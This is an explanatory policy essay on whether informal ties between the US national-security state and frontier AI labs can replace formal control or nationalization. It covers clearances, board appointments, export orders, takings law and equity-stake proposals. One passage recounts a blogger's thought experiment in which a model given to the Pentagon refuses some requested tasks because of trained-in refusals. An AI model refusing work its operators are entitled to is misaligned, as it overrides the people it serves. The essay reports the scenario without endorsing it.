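# Can informal national-security ties to AI labs replace formal state control?

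## What the ties are and what they would have to replace

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best-known American-owned labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and none is government-owned. Their models can find flaws in software, assist military planners and do a growing share of scientific work, so the US government has reason to care what the labs build, when they release it and who may use it. Governments have sometimes responded to such concerns with nationalization, taking ownership and control of a company or part of its work. The US government has not nationalized any AI lab, but it has ties to people inside them. Former intelligence and defense officials sit on the companies' boards and councils or work for them, some lab employees hold security clearances, and a few technology executives serve part-time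 as Army officers.

Some commentators hold that these ties already give the state as much influence as it needs. Critics answer that such influence fails at the first serious disagreement, or that it leaves neither side free to judge the other.

### The three ties

Labs recruit people who have recently run parts of the national-security state, as directors, advisers or employees. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024. In November 2026 it hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army Secretary two months earlier, for a national-security role (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role*). Rogelberg (2026) describes the hire as part of a trend toward defense work at the company in *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, and cites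 Gwanhoo Lee, an American University professor, on the possible conflict of interest. A former official brings contacts and knowledge of how departments reach decisions, but no longer has the authority to make those decisions.

A security clearance is the government's finding that a person may receive classified information. Anthropic had put its model Claude into classified government systems before its dispute with the Pentagon early in 2026, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Engineers who maintain a model on such systems need clearances. Clearances also let officials speak frankly to a lab's staff about foreign threats. A clearance imposes personal duties on the holder, above all secrecy, but doesn't restrict how the employer runs its business. The company gives up some of that freedom if it seeks a facility clearance, because the government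 then sets conditions on its ownership, management and security.

Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps, is an Army Reserve unit for technology executives. Its members receive direct commissions, meaning they are appointed as officers because of their civilian expertise. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, entered as a lieutenant colonel with the first group in June 2025 (Sampson 2026, *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit*). Members advise senior Army leaders and keep their civilian careers, according to MeriTalk's *Army Commissions 3 More Tech Executives Into Executive Innovation Corps*. One person can also have more than one kind of tie. Driscoll commissioned the second group in June 2026 and joined OpenAI less than five months later.

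### From informal ties to full ownership

An informal tie is a personal or voluntary link between the state and a lab that, however close, gives the state no legal power to decide for the lab. Formal control is a legal power to command, forbid, license or own, whether or not the lab agrees. Weil's oath binds him but gives the Army no vote on what OpenAI releases. One can tell the two apart by what officials can do after the lab has refused.

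Several arrangements lie between a lab the state leaves alone and one it owns. Under arm's-length regulation, the lab and the government each make their own decisions, and either can refuse, criticize or penalize the other. The government's power comes from general rules that courts enforce. Few federal rules are written for frontier models. In early December 2026, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for oversight.

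Voluntary agreements have filled much of that space. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that, under an executive order of June 2, 2026, labs may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. President Donald Trump had withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. On September 29 six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by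 the end of 2026 and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by January 31, 2027. A company that missed either date would not be breaking the law.

The government can use legal powers to direct or restrict a company without buying it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private production and set its priorities for national defense. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI used the act to require developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and details of large computing clusters, until Trump revoked the order in 2025. Export controls work through licenses, and the Commerce Department can impose a new license requirement on a single firm by private notice, called an "is-informed" letter, according to S&P Global. A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it can bar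 the supplier from government work. In 2026 the government used both an is-informed letter and a supply-chain risk designation against Anthropic.

Part ownership is so far a proposal. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Trump spoke warmly in June 2026 of making the public a partner in the AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described one version, a public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic kept out of it. More ownership need not mean more control. A small donated stake may bring the government dividends but no say in the company, while a letter from the Commerce Department can shut down a product in an afternoon even if the government owns no shares.

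In 2024, the governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke defined total nationalization as the government turning a private organization into a public asset and taking full ownership and control of it. They contrasted this with soft nationalization, a wide range of policy levers that a government can use to increase its control over a private organization's direction, impact and applications without taking full ownership. They sorted the levers into thirteen groups, each running from light to heavy. The compute group, for example, runs from mandatory reporting to state ownership of the major clusters. The term may be too broad, since it covers both a one-off government contract and the power to appoint a lab's executives. Most American industries are extensively regulated, and few people would say that the state has nationalized them even softly.

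Cheng and Katzke's list also includes board seats, advisers and security clearances, which labs now have by choice but which the state would impose. The state could force its own representatives onto a lab's board, with votes on key issues. Cheng and Katzke cite the federal rescue of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 as the model. The state could also create permanent advisory posts within a lab's leadership and require the company to consult whoever holds them, and it could make clearances a condition of work for key researchers. A retired general whom OpenAI invites onto its board may hold the same position as a government appointee, but OpenAI chose him, he owes his legal duties as a director to the company, and no government department can recall him. Former officials on boards are evidence of state control only if something in practice makes up for those differences.

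### What nationalization would give the state

A government would want to own an AI lab as a means to other ends. The Cairo Review's essay identifies the underlying issues as custody of the models, authority over their release, access to them and the final right to decide. In more detail, a government could hope to gain six things by nationalizing a lab, and informal ties can replace nationalization only to the extent that they provide these things.

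Early knowledge of capabilities and incidents comes first, because a government cannot act on what it doesn't know about. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, according to Ya Libnan's reprint. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that an emergency review group formed. Any intelligence service would want to learn of such a result before the public did and check it independently. Commerce Under Secretary Kessler said earlier in the year that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, pointing to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Incidents are harder to check independently, because often only people at the lab see them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*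 (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that began work in October, has told labs to report incidents. Its charter leaves open whether the law should require such reports, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

A say over release is the power to delay, restrict or stop a model. In June 2026 officials tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to hold back its new models, according to an official cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Commerce then barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer to comply. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to partners approved by the administration, at the government's request, as Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.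 OpenAI had just seen Commerce restrict Anthropic's models, so the case cannot show how much a request alone would have achieved.

Officials may also want to use a model without its maker having a veto. Anthropic accepted national-security work with two exclusions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not forbid lawful uses, and the dispute led to the supply-chain designation, which Anthropic is contesting in court. A government that owned the lab would face such objections only from its own staff.

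Protecting secrets and vetting people involves preventing theft and espionage and deciding who may have access to the most dangerous systems. Commerce's June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the United States. When the department eased the order on June 26, it had to exempt those employees explicitly. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the exemption. Vetting people by nationality is crude. A security clearance is a better tool because it requires investigating the individual, although it covers only the people who apply.

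The fifth aim is priority access to computing power and talent. In wartime a government might want a lab's chips and best researchers working on its own problems immediately. According to Univision's *Trump integra a ejecutivos de Meta, OpenAI y Palantir al Ejército*, members of Detachment 201 give the Army about 120 hours a year, or three ordinary working weeks, and otherwise work for their employers. For computing power the state has a stronger tool in the Defense Production Act, though Biden's 2023 order used it to obtain information, not to claim computing capacity. Even state ownership would achieve only part of this aim, because the state can take over a data center but researchers can resign. Cheng and Katzke note that government allocation of AI talent would amount to conscription.

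Accountability to law is the aim that nationalization could most easily damage. On November 5, 2026, the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving advanced AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors can bring such a case against a private lab because the lab is not part of the government. A state-owned lab would answer to Congress for its budget, but the government would be both running the lab and enforcing the law against it. The state also needs a legal basis for its own use of power, and compulsory measures can be weak on this point. A Harvard Law Review blog essay describes the difficulty of fitting access to Anthropic's models into export law's definitions of "export" and "release".

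### Whether the state will stop at ties, and whether it should

The claim that ties can replace nationalization may be a forecast that the US government will be content with them or a judgement that it should be. Officials' future actions will test the forecast, while the judgement depends on how many of the six aims the ties achieve and how much independence each side gives up.

In a forecast that they said was not a recommendation, Cheng and Katzke expected Washington to turn to total nationalization only as a last resort. They reasoned that the labs are tied to companies worth trillions of dollars, a takeover would meet fierce legal and political resistance, and policymakers believe that private competition keeps the country ahead. In the Cairo Review essay's similar account, the government first seeks visibility into the labs, then attaches conditions to what they may train and release,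 then draws them into classified work and military supply. A takeover becomes a serious option only if those steps disappoint or a crisis intervenes, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a large training run that officials learn about too late. An objection to both accounts is that a president who believed a lab was about to build something decisive might disregard the cost and legal difficulty that deter governments in ordinary times.

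In both forecasts, the state's compulsory powers grow while the labs stay privately owned, and the state does not rely on informal ties. The orders of 2026 fit this pattern. It is therefore much safer to predict that the government will not buy or seize the labs than to predict that it will rely only on friendly directors and engineers with security clearances.

Opinions differ widely on whether the state should control AI. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and attributes calls for state control to a pattern that recurs with every major technology. Anthropic's position lies between the two. Its *Statement on the US government directive to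 suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the day it lost its models to the Commerce order, repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it uses a transparent process set out in statute. In late November Amodei asked Congress for legislation along those lines. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture because large labs could absorb fixed compliance costs that small firms could not.

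## The view that informal ties are enough

Someone who opposes both a government takeover and new statutory controls can argue that Washington already gets what it needs from the labs. The strongest form of the argument has four premises. First, the state wants only a few things from a lab, mainly the use of its models, the protection of its secrets and early warning of danger, and owning the company would add little to these. Second, ownership would cost an enormous amount and damage what the state had bought. Third, people who know and trust each other share information sooner than a law could force them to. Fourth, the labs depend on Washington for contracts, electricity, permits and export policy, so they anticipate its wishes.

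No prominent writer appears to defend all four premises together. Cheng and Katzke accept the two premises about ownership, but many of the substitutes they list are compulsory. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, and his co-author Nicholas Zamiska call for partnership between the state and the software industry. The Army and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, argue for personal contact and candor. Two scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, give the clearest account of the labs' dependence on Washington, which they regard as a danger.

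### What ownership would add

A government that wants to use a model can buy access to it. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program, grew this way. According to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026), the state supplied money and light oversight and left the companies free to develop the system, and in 2024 Anthropic built Claude into Palantir's infrastructure. Private companies can also keep their work secret. Lockheed developed the U-2 spy plane and the F-117 stealth aircraft under contracts and clearances that bound its staff.

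Warnings about dangerous capabilities depend even less on who owns the lab. If the Treasury owned Anthropic, officials would still learn of a dangerous capability only if the engineers who found it recognized the danger and reported it. The government can demand reports as a customer as well as a shareholder.

Karp and Zamiska's book *The Technological Republic* (2025) fits this reasoning. In a passage cited by Il Foglio, Karp holds that the United States and its allies will need a partnership between the state and the software industry to keep their dominance. Il Foglio stresses that he means cooperation, not nationalization. Karp has a commercial interest in this view, since Palantir earns part of its revenue from such partnerships. In September 2026 he told CNBC that many of Palantir's clients would end up suing two of its competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, unless the state nationalized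 them. He also suggested that the labs had begun to talk of government intervention partly to escape legal liability.

Ownership would clearly let the government remove a maker's veto over how it uses a model, but the gain may be smaller than it looks. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a blogger who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, imagines Anthropic agreeing to give the Pentagon its latest model without the contested terms of service. Officials then find that the model refuses some tasks because training has built the refusals into its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Anthropic refuses to retrain it until the government compels it to, and the people who know how to do the work are the ones who objected. A real lab's staff may be more willing to comply than jhallard supposes, but the imagined case shows that legal title to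 a model would not by itself give officials the model they want.

### The price of a takeover

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes, which courts ordinarily measure by market value. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the Nasdaq, November 19, 2026, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. OpenAI's latest funding round values it at $1.25 trillion, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Buying both at those prices would cost $3 trillion. xAI has merged with SpaceX, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Adding SpaceX at its market value of about $1.95 trillion would bring the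 total close to $5 trillion, although much of that would pay for rockets and satellites. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division have no separate price because they are parts of much larger companies.

Federal departments had awarded the chipmaker Intel about $11 billion before the government took 9.9 percent of its shares in 2025, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. The two stand-alone labs would cost roughly 270 times that amount.

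A state that bought the labs would also take on their obligations. Anthropic has promised its partners, including Amazon and Google, nearly $900 billion for computing power, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). That is about thirteen years of revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, when the company took in $17 billion. Investors have already weighed these costs against the growth they expect, so the $900 billion should not be added to the purchase price. But if a takeover drove customers away, the state would still owe the money without getting that growth.

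Some advocates of public ownership think the government could acquire its stake without paying for it. Senator Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, that gives the public half of every company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). In LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, supporters of such a tax cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, and reason that Congress may likewise collect one in shares. The law professor Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that calling the transfer a tax changes nothing, since a government could also take over a house and call that a tax payable in land-use rights. Somin's argument is stronger on the Sanders plan,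 because the senator openly wants control as well as revenue, and the oyster shells gave Maryland no control over the packing houses. A smaller tax in non-voting shares would be harder to attack.

A government might also try to take the model without taking over the company. According to a Lawfare article on AI regulation, the constitutional status of intellectual property is unsettled. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to let a patent holder bring a constitutional claim against the government for infringement, and in 2018 the Supreme Court described patents as "public franchises". But secret model weights look more like trade secrets than patents, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. A lab would therefore have a serious claim for compensation if the state copied its weights.

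The high price of nationalizing an AI lab could fall quickly in a crash. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed in the Guardian that Washington consider nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if the market finds them financially unviable, according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026). Valuations already swing widely. Investors were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion for Anthropic shortly before its listing, and it briefly reached $2 trillion on the first morning of trading.

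### The limits on a president acting alone

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorized the seizure, and the majority found that the president had no power of his own to order it. In a separate opinion that has guided later courts, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when the president defies what Congress has decided.

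No current statute plainly authorizes a president to seize an AI lab. The Defense Production Act is the most likely candidate, but according to a Lawfare analysis of the Pentagon's threat to use it against Anthropic, Congress designed its powers of compulsion for steel mills and tank factories, and they map "awkwardly" onto a dispute over AI safety limits. Even if a lab's owners agreed to sell, the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 lets an agency acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only under a law that specifically authorizes it, and Congress would have to appropriate the money. *Youngstown* therefore protects the labs from a president acting alone but not from Congress, which could remove all these obstacles with one act.

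Smaller stakes face much lower legal barriers. The Trump administration acquired a share of Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it a say in certain company decisions. Both companies formally consented. Lawfare observes that companies are unlikely to challenge a deal in court after agreeing to it, even if some agreed under duress. The legal case against nationalization, though strong against seizing a whole company, is therefore weak against a negotiated minority stake.

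### What a takeover might destroy

A frontier lab, unlike a steel mill, may not keep most of its value when its managers leave, because much of that value lies in what a few hundred people know, and California law lets them leave for a rival at will. In jhallard's scenario, staff stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers resign, and their teams need reorganizing. Investors lower their valuation of the company because of political risk, which makes its computing contracts harder to finance. By the end, "the government achieves control over a company that is no longer at the frontier".

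This is one insider's thought experiment, and it assumes that the lab resists. A takeover that the staff supported, after an attack or a severe accident, might go differently. In the scenario, clearance requirements also contribute to the lab's decline, because they restrict which employees may talk to each other. Closer ties can therefore do a milder form of the damage that makes state ownership unattractive.

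Government ownership would also hurt competition. In *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* (2026), Cato scholars Jennifer Huddleston and Tad DeHaven warn that a regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that lowers the value of a company the government partly owns, and that procurement officers may favor that company over its rivals. Cheng and Katzke also list lost competition among the reasons Washington would avoid a takeover.

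### Trust and early warning

Clayton has made the most direct case for candor. In October 2026 he called for a dialogue between companies and government that is "candid and comprehensive", so that "each step we make, the government is informed" (MeriTalk, 2026). He was speaking as an official who wants more information from the labs and has not ruled out compelling them to give it.

The U.S. Army's announcement, *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), describes the unit as a way to "bridge the commercial-military tech gap" and to let technology professionals serve "without leaving their careers". It gives the unit's executives no role in warning the government about their employers. An advocate of informal ties therefore also has to claim that working together builds a habit of frankness that will matter when something goes wrong at a lab.

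That claim is plausible. A reporting law has to define in advance what companies must report, to whom and by when, but the most worrying discoveries in AI tend to be ones nobody thought to define. Suppose an engineer gets a strange result on a Friday and cannot tell whether it matters. The company's legal duty to report begins only when it decides that the result meets the definition, and its lawyers will want to study the wording first because a report can become evidence in a prosecution. If the engineer's manager knows someone at the National Security Agency and is free to talk, the two can discuss the result that weekend.

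Aviation offers some support for this view. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported this way. Regulators learn about many near misses through this channel. But it works because a formal rule protects the people who use it, and it operates alongside a requirement that pilots and airlines report serious accidents. A lab employee who calls an old colleague in government has no comparable protection. Directors owe their company confidentiality, and most engineers have signed agreements not to disclose its secrets. The people best placed to give an early warning may be breaching these obligations if they do so without the company's approval.

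### Dependence on Washington

A lab needs chips, electricity and data center sites to build its next model, and government decisions affect the supply of all three. Officials could press chip suppliers to change the order of deliveries, as jhallard suggests, or press grid operators and permitting bodies to favor more cooperative labs. Export rules determine which foreigners may use a model, and the Pentagon decides whose systems it will buy. Huddleston and DeHaven conclude that a "voluntary" stake in these companies could not be a normal commercial deal, because Washington can influence what they pay, where they sell and how fast they expand. They argue that the government should therefore keep its distance, but an advocate of informal ties can conclude that it doesn't need to buy a stake.

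Influence of this kind works through what the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the rule of anticipated reactions, in which people adjust their conduct to what a powerful party would do if displeased, often before that party has said anything. A lab's executives might delay a release, drop a contested clause from a contract or hire a former official because they expect to need another permit or export license. Six companies signed the White House accord although no law required them to. Anthropic's stock market listing may strengthen the effect at that company, since a quarrel with the administration would now affect its share price within minutes.

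Anticipation of Washington's wishes is hard to measure, because a company that does what Washington would like may have wanted the same thing. It also varies from lab to lab. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for help with coding, so the company could survive losing a Pentagon contract, and it kept its two exclusions despite the Pentagon's threats. Washington, in turn, increasingly relies on private firms to assess and control their own systems, according to a report summarized in IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, so officials also have reasons to avoid a rupture.

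Even so, the argument relies most on the premise that the labs depend on Washington. Cost and law are reasons against buying the labs, but a government persuaded by them could still turn to licensing or mandatory inspection, as Cheng and Katzke expect. Trust between officials and lab staff might give officials early warning of a dangerous model, but it would not let them stop a release that the lab was determined to make. Only the labs' need for federal goodwill explains why a company would give way when it disagrees. The labs need that goodwill because officials can lawfully withhold contracts, permits and export licenses, so the argument is open to the objection that voluntary cooperation rests on threats.

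## The view that only formal powers will do

People who want formal control over the labs suspect that labs give way to officials mainly because officials can withhold contracts, permits and licenses, and that the retired generals on lab boards add very little. They disagree about whether the state should own the companies, but they all argue that a lab that cooperates voluntarily can stop during a serious disagreement, when officials need its cooperation most. Officials also cannot enforce an informal understanding in court, and it lasts only as long as the people who reached it keep their jobs.

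In November 2026 the White House almost lost one of its informal ties to the AI industry. Nvidia designs many of the chips on which labs train their models, and its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a close ally of Trump. According to Mint's *Maybe I should do it*, the board removed him over alleged misconduct, then took him back less than two weeks later, allegedly under intense lobbying from the White House. His return is not clear evidence that informal ties are enough, because the directors also had to consider the Commerce Department's power to decide case by case whether Nvidia may sell certain AI chips to China.

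A new president can also cancel formal powers on the first day if they rest on an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers. The worry about successors is therefore a reason to prefer acts of Congress to executive orders.

### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists study the link between threats and voluntary cooperation under the name "shadow of hierarchy". According to Norio Kazama of Doshisha University, the German scholar Fritz Scharpf proposed the idea in the 1990s as the condition under which coordinating by negotiation produces good results. Hierarchy here means the decisions that legislatures and governments can impose. Its shadow is the way people respond when they expect such decisions, even if officials never make them.

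Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008), in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, ask whether rules that industries and regulators make outside the legislature can work without the threat of legislation. They treat that threat as a matter of probability, because a firm considers how likely legislators are to act and what they would do.

Suppose, for illustration, that a law would cost a lab $100 million and the lab thinks Congress is 50% likely to pass it. A voluntary pledge that cuts the likelihood to 10% saves the lab $40 million on average, so a lab that cares only about money will sign if the pledge costs less than that. If the likelihood were 5% without the pledge, the pledge could save at most $5 million. Once the threat of a law has gone, the lab saves money by keeping the pledge only if breaking it would bring the threat back.

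Case studies from Europe mostly support the theory. Héritier and Eckert (2008) examined how the paper and plastics industries came to regulate themselves. Plastics producers acted because the European Commission threatened to legislate, and paper producers because it threatened to tighten existing law. The Commission then neither monitored the promises strictly nor penalized failures. Self-regulation in plastics achieved little as a result, but paper companies had market reasons to comply. Disagreement within the Commission had also weakened its threat, since its environment department wanted a law and its enterprise department preferred self-regulation.

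In European energy policy, informal contact and legal threat worked together. The European Commission lacked expertise on energy markets, so it drew on the Florence Energy Forum, where regulators and companies met without formal authority. But Héritier and Lehmkuhl report that the Commission kept the option of legislating and used that threat to break deadlocks by giving participants a reason to agree.

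A credible threat of legislation is not always enough to make self-regulation work. Niclas Meyer studied intermodal transport, in which goods travel in one container by ship, rail and road. Self-regulation failed there even though the companies believed that the Commission would legislate and public authorities had fairly strong control over the private negotiations.

If the theory applies to AI labs, informal ties would complement formal powers. Former officials and cleared engineers can tell the government what is happening and what a workable rule would look like, while the prospect of a law gives a reluctant company a reason to listen. A government that gave up the option of legislating because it was on good terms with the labs might therefore lose those good terms.

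An advocate of informal ties can reply that the threat of Washington's existing powers already influences labs. The executive branch's powers certainly pose such a threat, since in 2026 it used an export order and a supply-chain designation against one lab. The threat of legislation looks much weaker, because Congress has passed no law on frontier models and Trump has promised never to "stifle" the industry. This difference matters because a company can be punished under a law only for conduct the law describes, while officials with discretion over contracts and exports can punish it for anything that displeases them, which gives a lab more reason to be agreeable than to be careful.

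The European evidence also comes from industries where results are easier to check than a lab's control of its models. Héritier and Lehmkuhl list the hypothesis that the more technically complex a field is, the less a government can control those it delegates to. If so, the threat of law would be less effective for AI, and inside knowledge would be more valuable.

### A forecast of staged escalation

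The essay in The Cairo Review forecasts how formal power over the labs will grow, without advocating it. The first stage is visibility, in which the government requires incident reports, model evaluations, security measures and disclosure of large computing clusters. The next is conditional permission, in which officials have a say over risky capabilities, limit the release of model weights and control access to the largest training runs. In the operational integration stage, labs develop some models in secret for the state, receive priority for chips and power, and put some of their capacity under government direction.

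By December 2026 parts of every stage existed, but they had not arrived in that order. Labs still share models before release voluntarily. The Super Intelligence Force is to consider whether the law should require incident reports, and its report to Trump is due early in 2027, according to Hindustan Times. Permission became conditional in June, when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Claude was already in classified systems, and by early June the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The government was using a lab's models for intelligence work before any law required the lab to report their dangers.

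The author expects two events that would come from the labs' success to speed up the process. One is a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold, such as finding unknown software flaws at scale, especially if its maker says that a general release would be unsafe. Anthropic did roughly that with Mythos in the spring. A lab that withholds a product as too dangerous has accepted the main premise behind state control, so its candor about risk strengthens the case for taking decisions away from it. The other event is military dependence. Once commanders rely on a model for targeting or warning, they will want assured access and the right to override its maker.

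The author expects a special regime for frontier labs that resembles the defense industry, with private owners, security clearances, mandatory reports and government priority in a crisis. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, which the author takes as a sign of contingency planning. The author suggests that cloud providers could also become something like regulators, because labs need their computers. One such provider, Amazon Web Services, reportedly alerted officials to the problem with Fable 5.

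According to the essay, a dispute over release usually creates pressure for new legal authority. That may still prove right, but the main results of the following six months were a voluntary accord and a task force. CNA reports that the accord's signatories promised on December 3 to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027.

### Public ownership

Senator Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company and to use its votes. His bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, 2026, would make companies pay a tax in stock. The stock would go into a fund that he values at about $7 trillion, and an annual payout of 5 percent would give every American more than $1,000. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund and vote its shares "to block decisions that hurt the American people",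 according to a bill summary quoted in AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). In Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*, Sanders says that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down".

The design suits that purpose better than it suits the Pentagon's. An owner with exactly half the votes can stop a release, but if the other half objects, it cannot order one or make a lab drop a restriction on military use. *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, a report by the news agency AFP carried by TAG24, gave the bill virtually no chance of passing. It also noted that Norway's national fund, which Sanders holds up as a model, caps its holding in any public company at 10 percent.

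Spencer Ackerman, a national-security journalist, went further in October and called for nationalizing the companies outright. His argument is about danger, so it would apply equally to profitable and failing labs.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders support public ownership only if the market rejects the labs. Under their plan, a public agency like the national laboratories would do the research and build the products, while local or regional utilities would run the data centers, as they do with water and power. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs. They would bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service and let those who objected leave. This conflicts with the evidence that a lab's value lies in a few people whom rivals are eager to hire.

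The collapse they set as a condition has not happened. Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of stock on November 18. According to Day's *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (2026), a polemic against the closed labs, this was the largest initial offering on record. They did not say when they expected the collapse.

### Stakes on the Intel model

Trump's idea of a government stake is much more modest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first suggested to the administration in early 2025 that the company donate shares, according to Tech Times. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted each leading AI company to give a 5 percent stake to a government fund (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A 5 percent stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation and would be worth $62.5 billion at its latest one. Anthropic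 had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

Trump, who had welcomed the idea in June, returned to it in an interview with TIME. He said no to nationalizing the frontier labs, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. Asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", Stan (2026) reported on October 1 in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. No stake in either company has been announced.

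His model is Intel. The government paid $8.9 billion for its stake in the chipmaker and took no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The stake was worth as much as $61 billion before the share price fell, and roughly $41 billion afterward, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. It is one of 43 equity deals in Trump's second term, many of which rest on legal authority that analysts call untested.

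The government's stake in Intel has done well as an investment. But a stake on the same terms would give the government little control over a lab, and it might even weaken the state's position. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that firms offer shares because they expect to get back more in favorable policy. In *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), Techdirt editor Mike Masnick instead describes Trump as demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. In both accounts, the stake is part of a bargain over how the government treats the lab, so an advocate of formal control has little reason to support it. Opponents of state ownership also dislike it. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that David Sacks attacked government equity and called Senator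 Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax".

### Karp's argument from liability

Alex Karp expects the labs themselves to ask for a takeover. In June he said that momentum favored the people who want to nationalize them, and that he had been warning other executives for six months, according to Fortune (2026). In September, according to NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*, he argued that companies are liable for what they build, so a lab that announces its product could cause enormous harm invites claims that it knew the danger and carried on. Because no company can bear unlimited liability, he said, the only way out is "to go to the government and say, 'Nationalise us, please.'"

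The argument has some merit. People can sue the federal government for damages only where Congress has allowed it, so a lab inside the government would have protection that a private company lacks. But Karp also predicted that a lab's value would collapse when it offered the state half its business, and again when government appointees joined the board.

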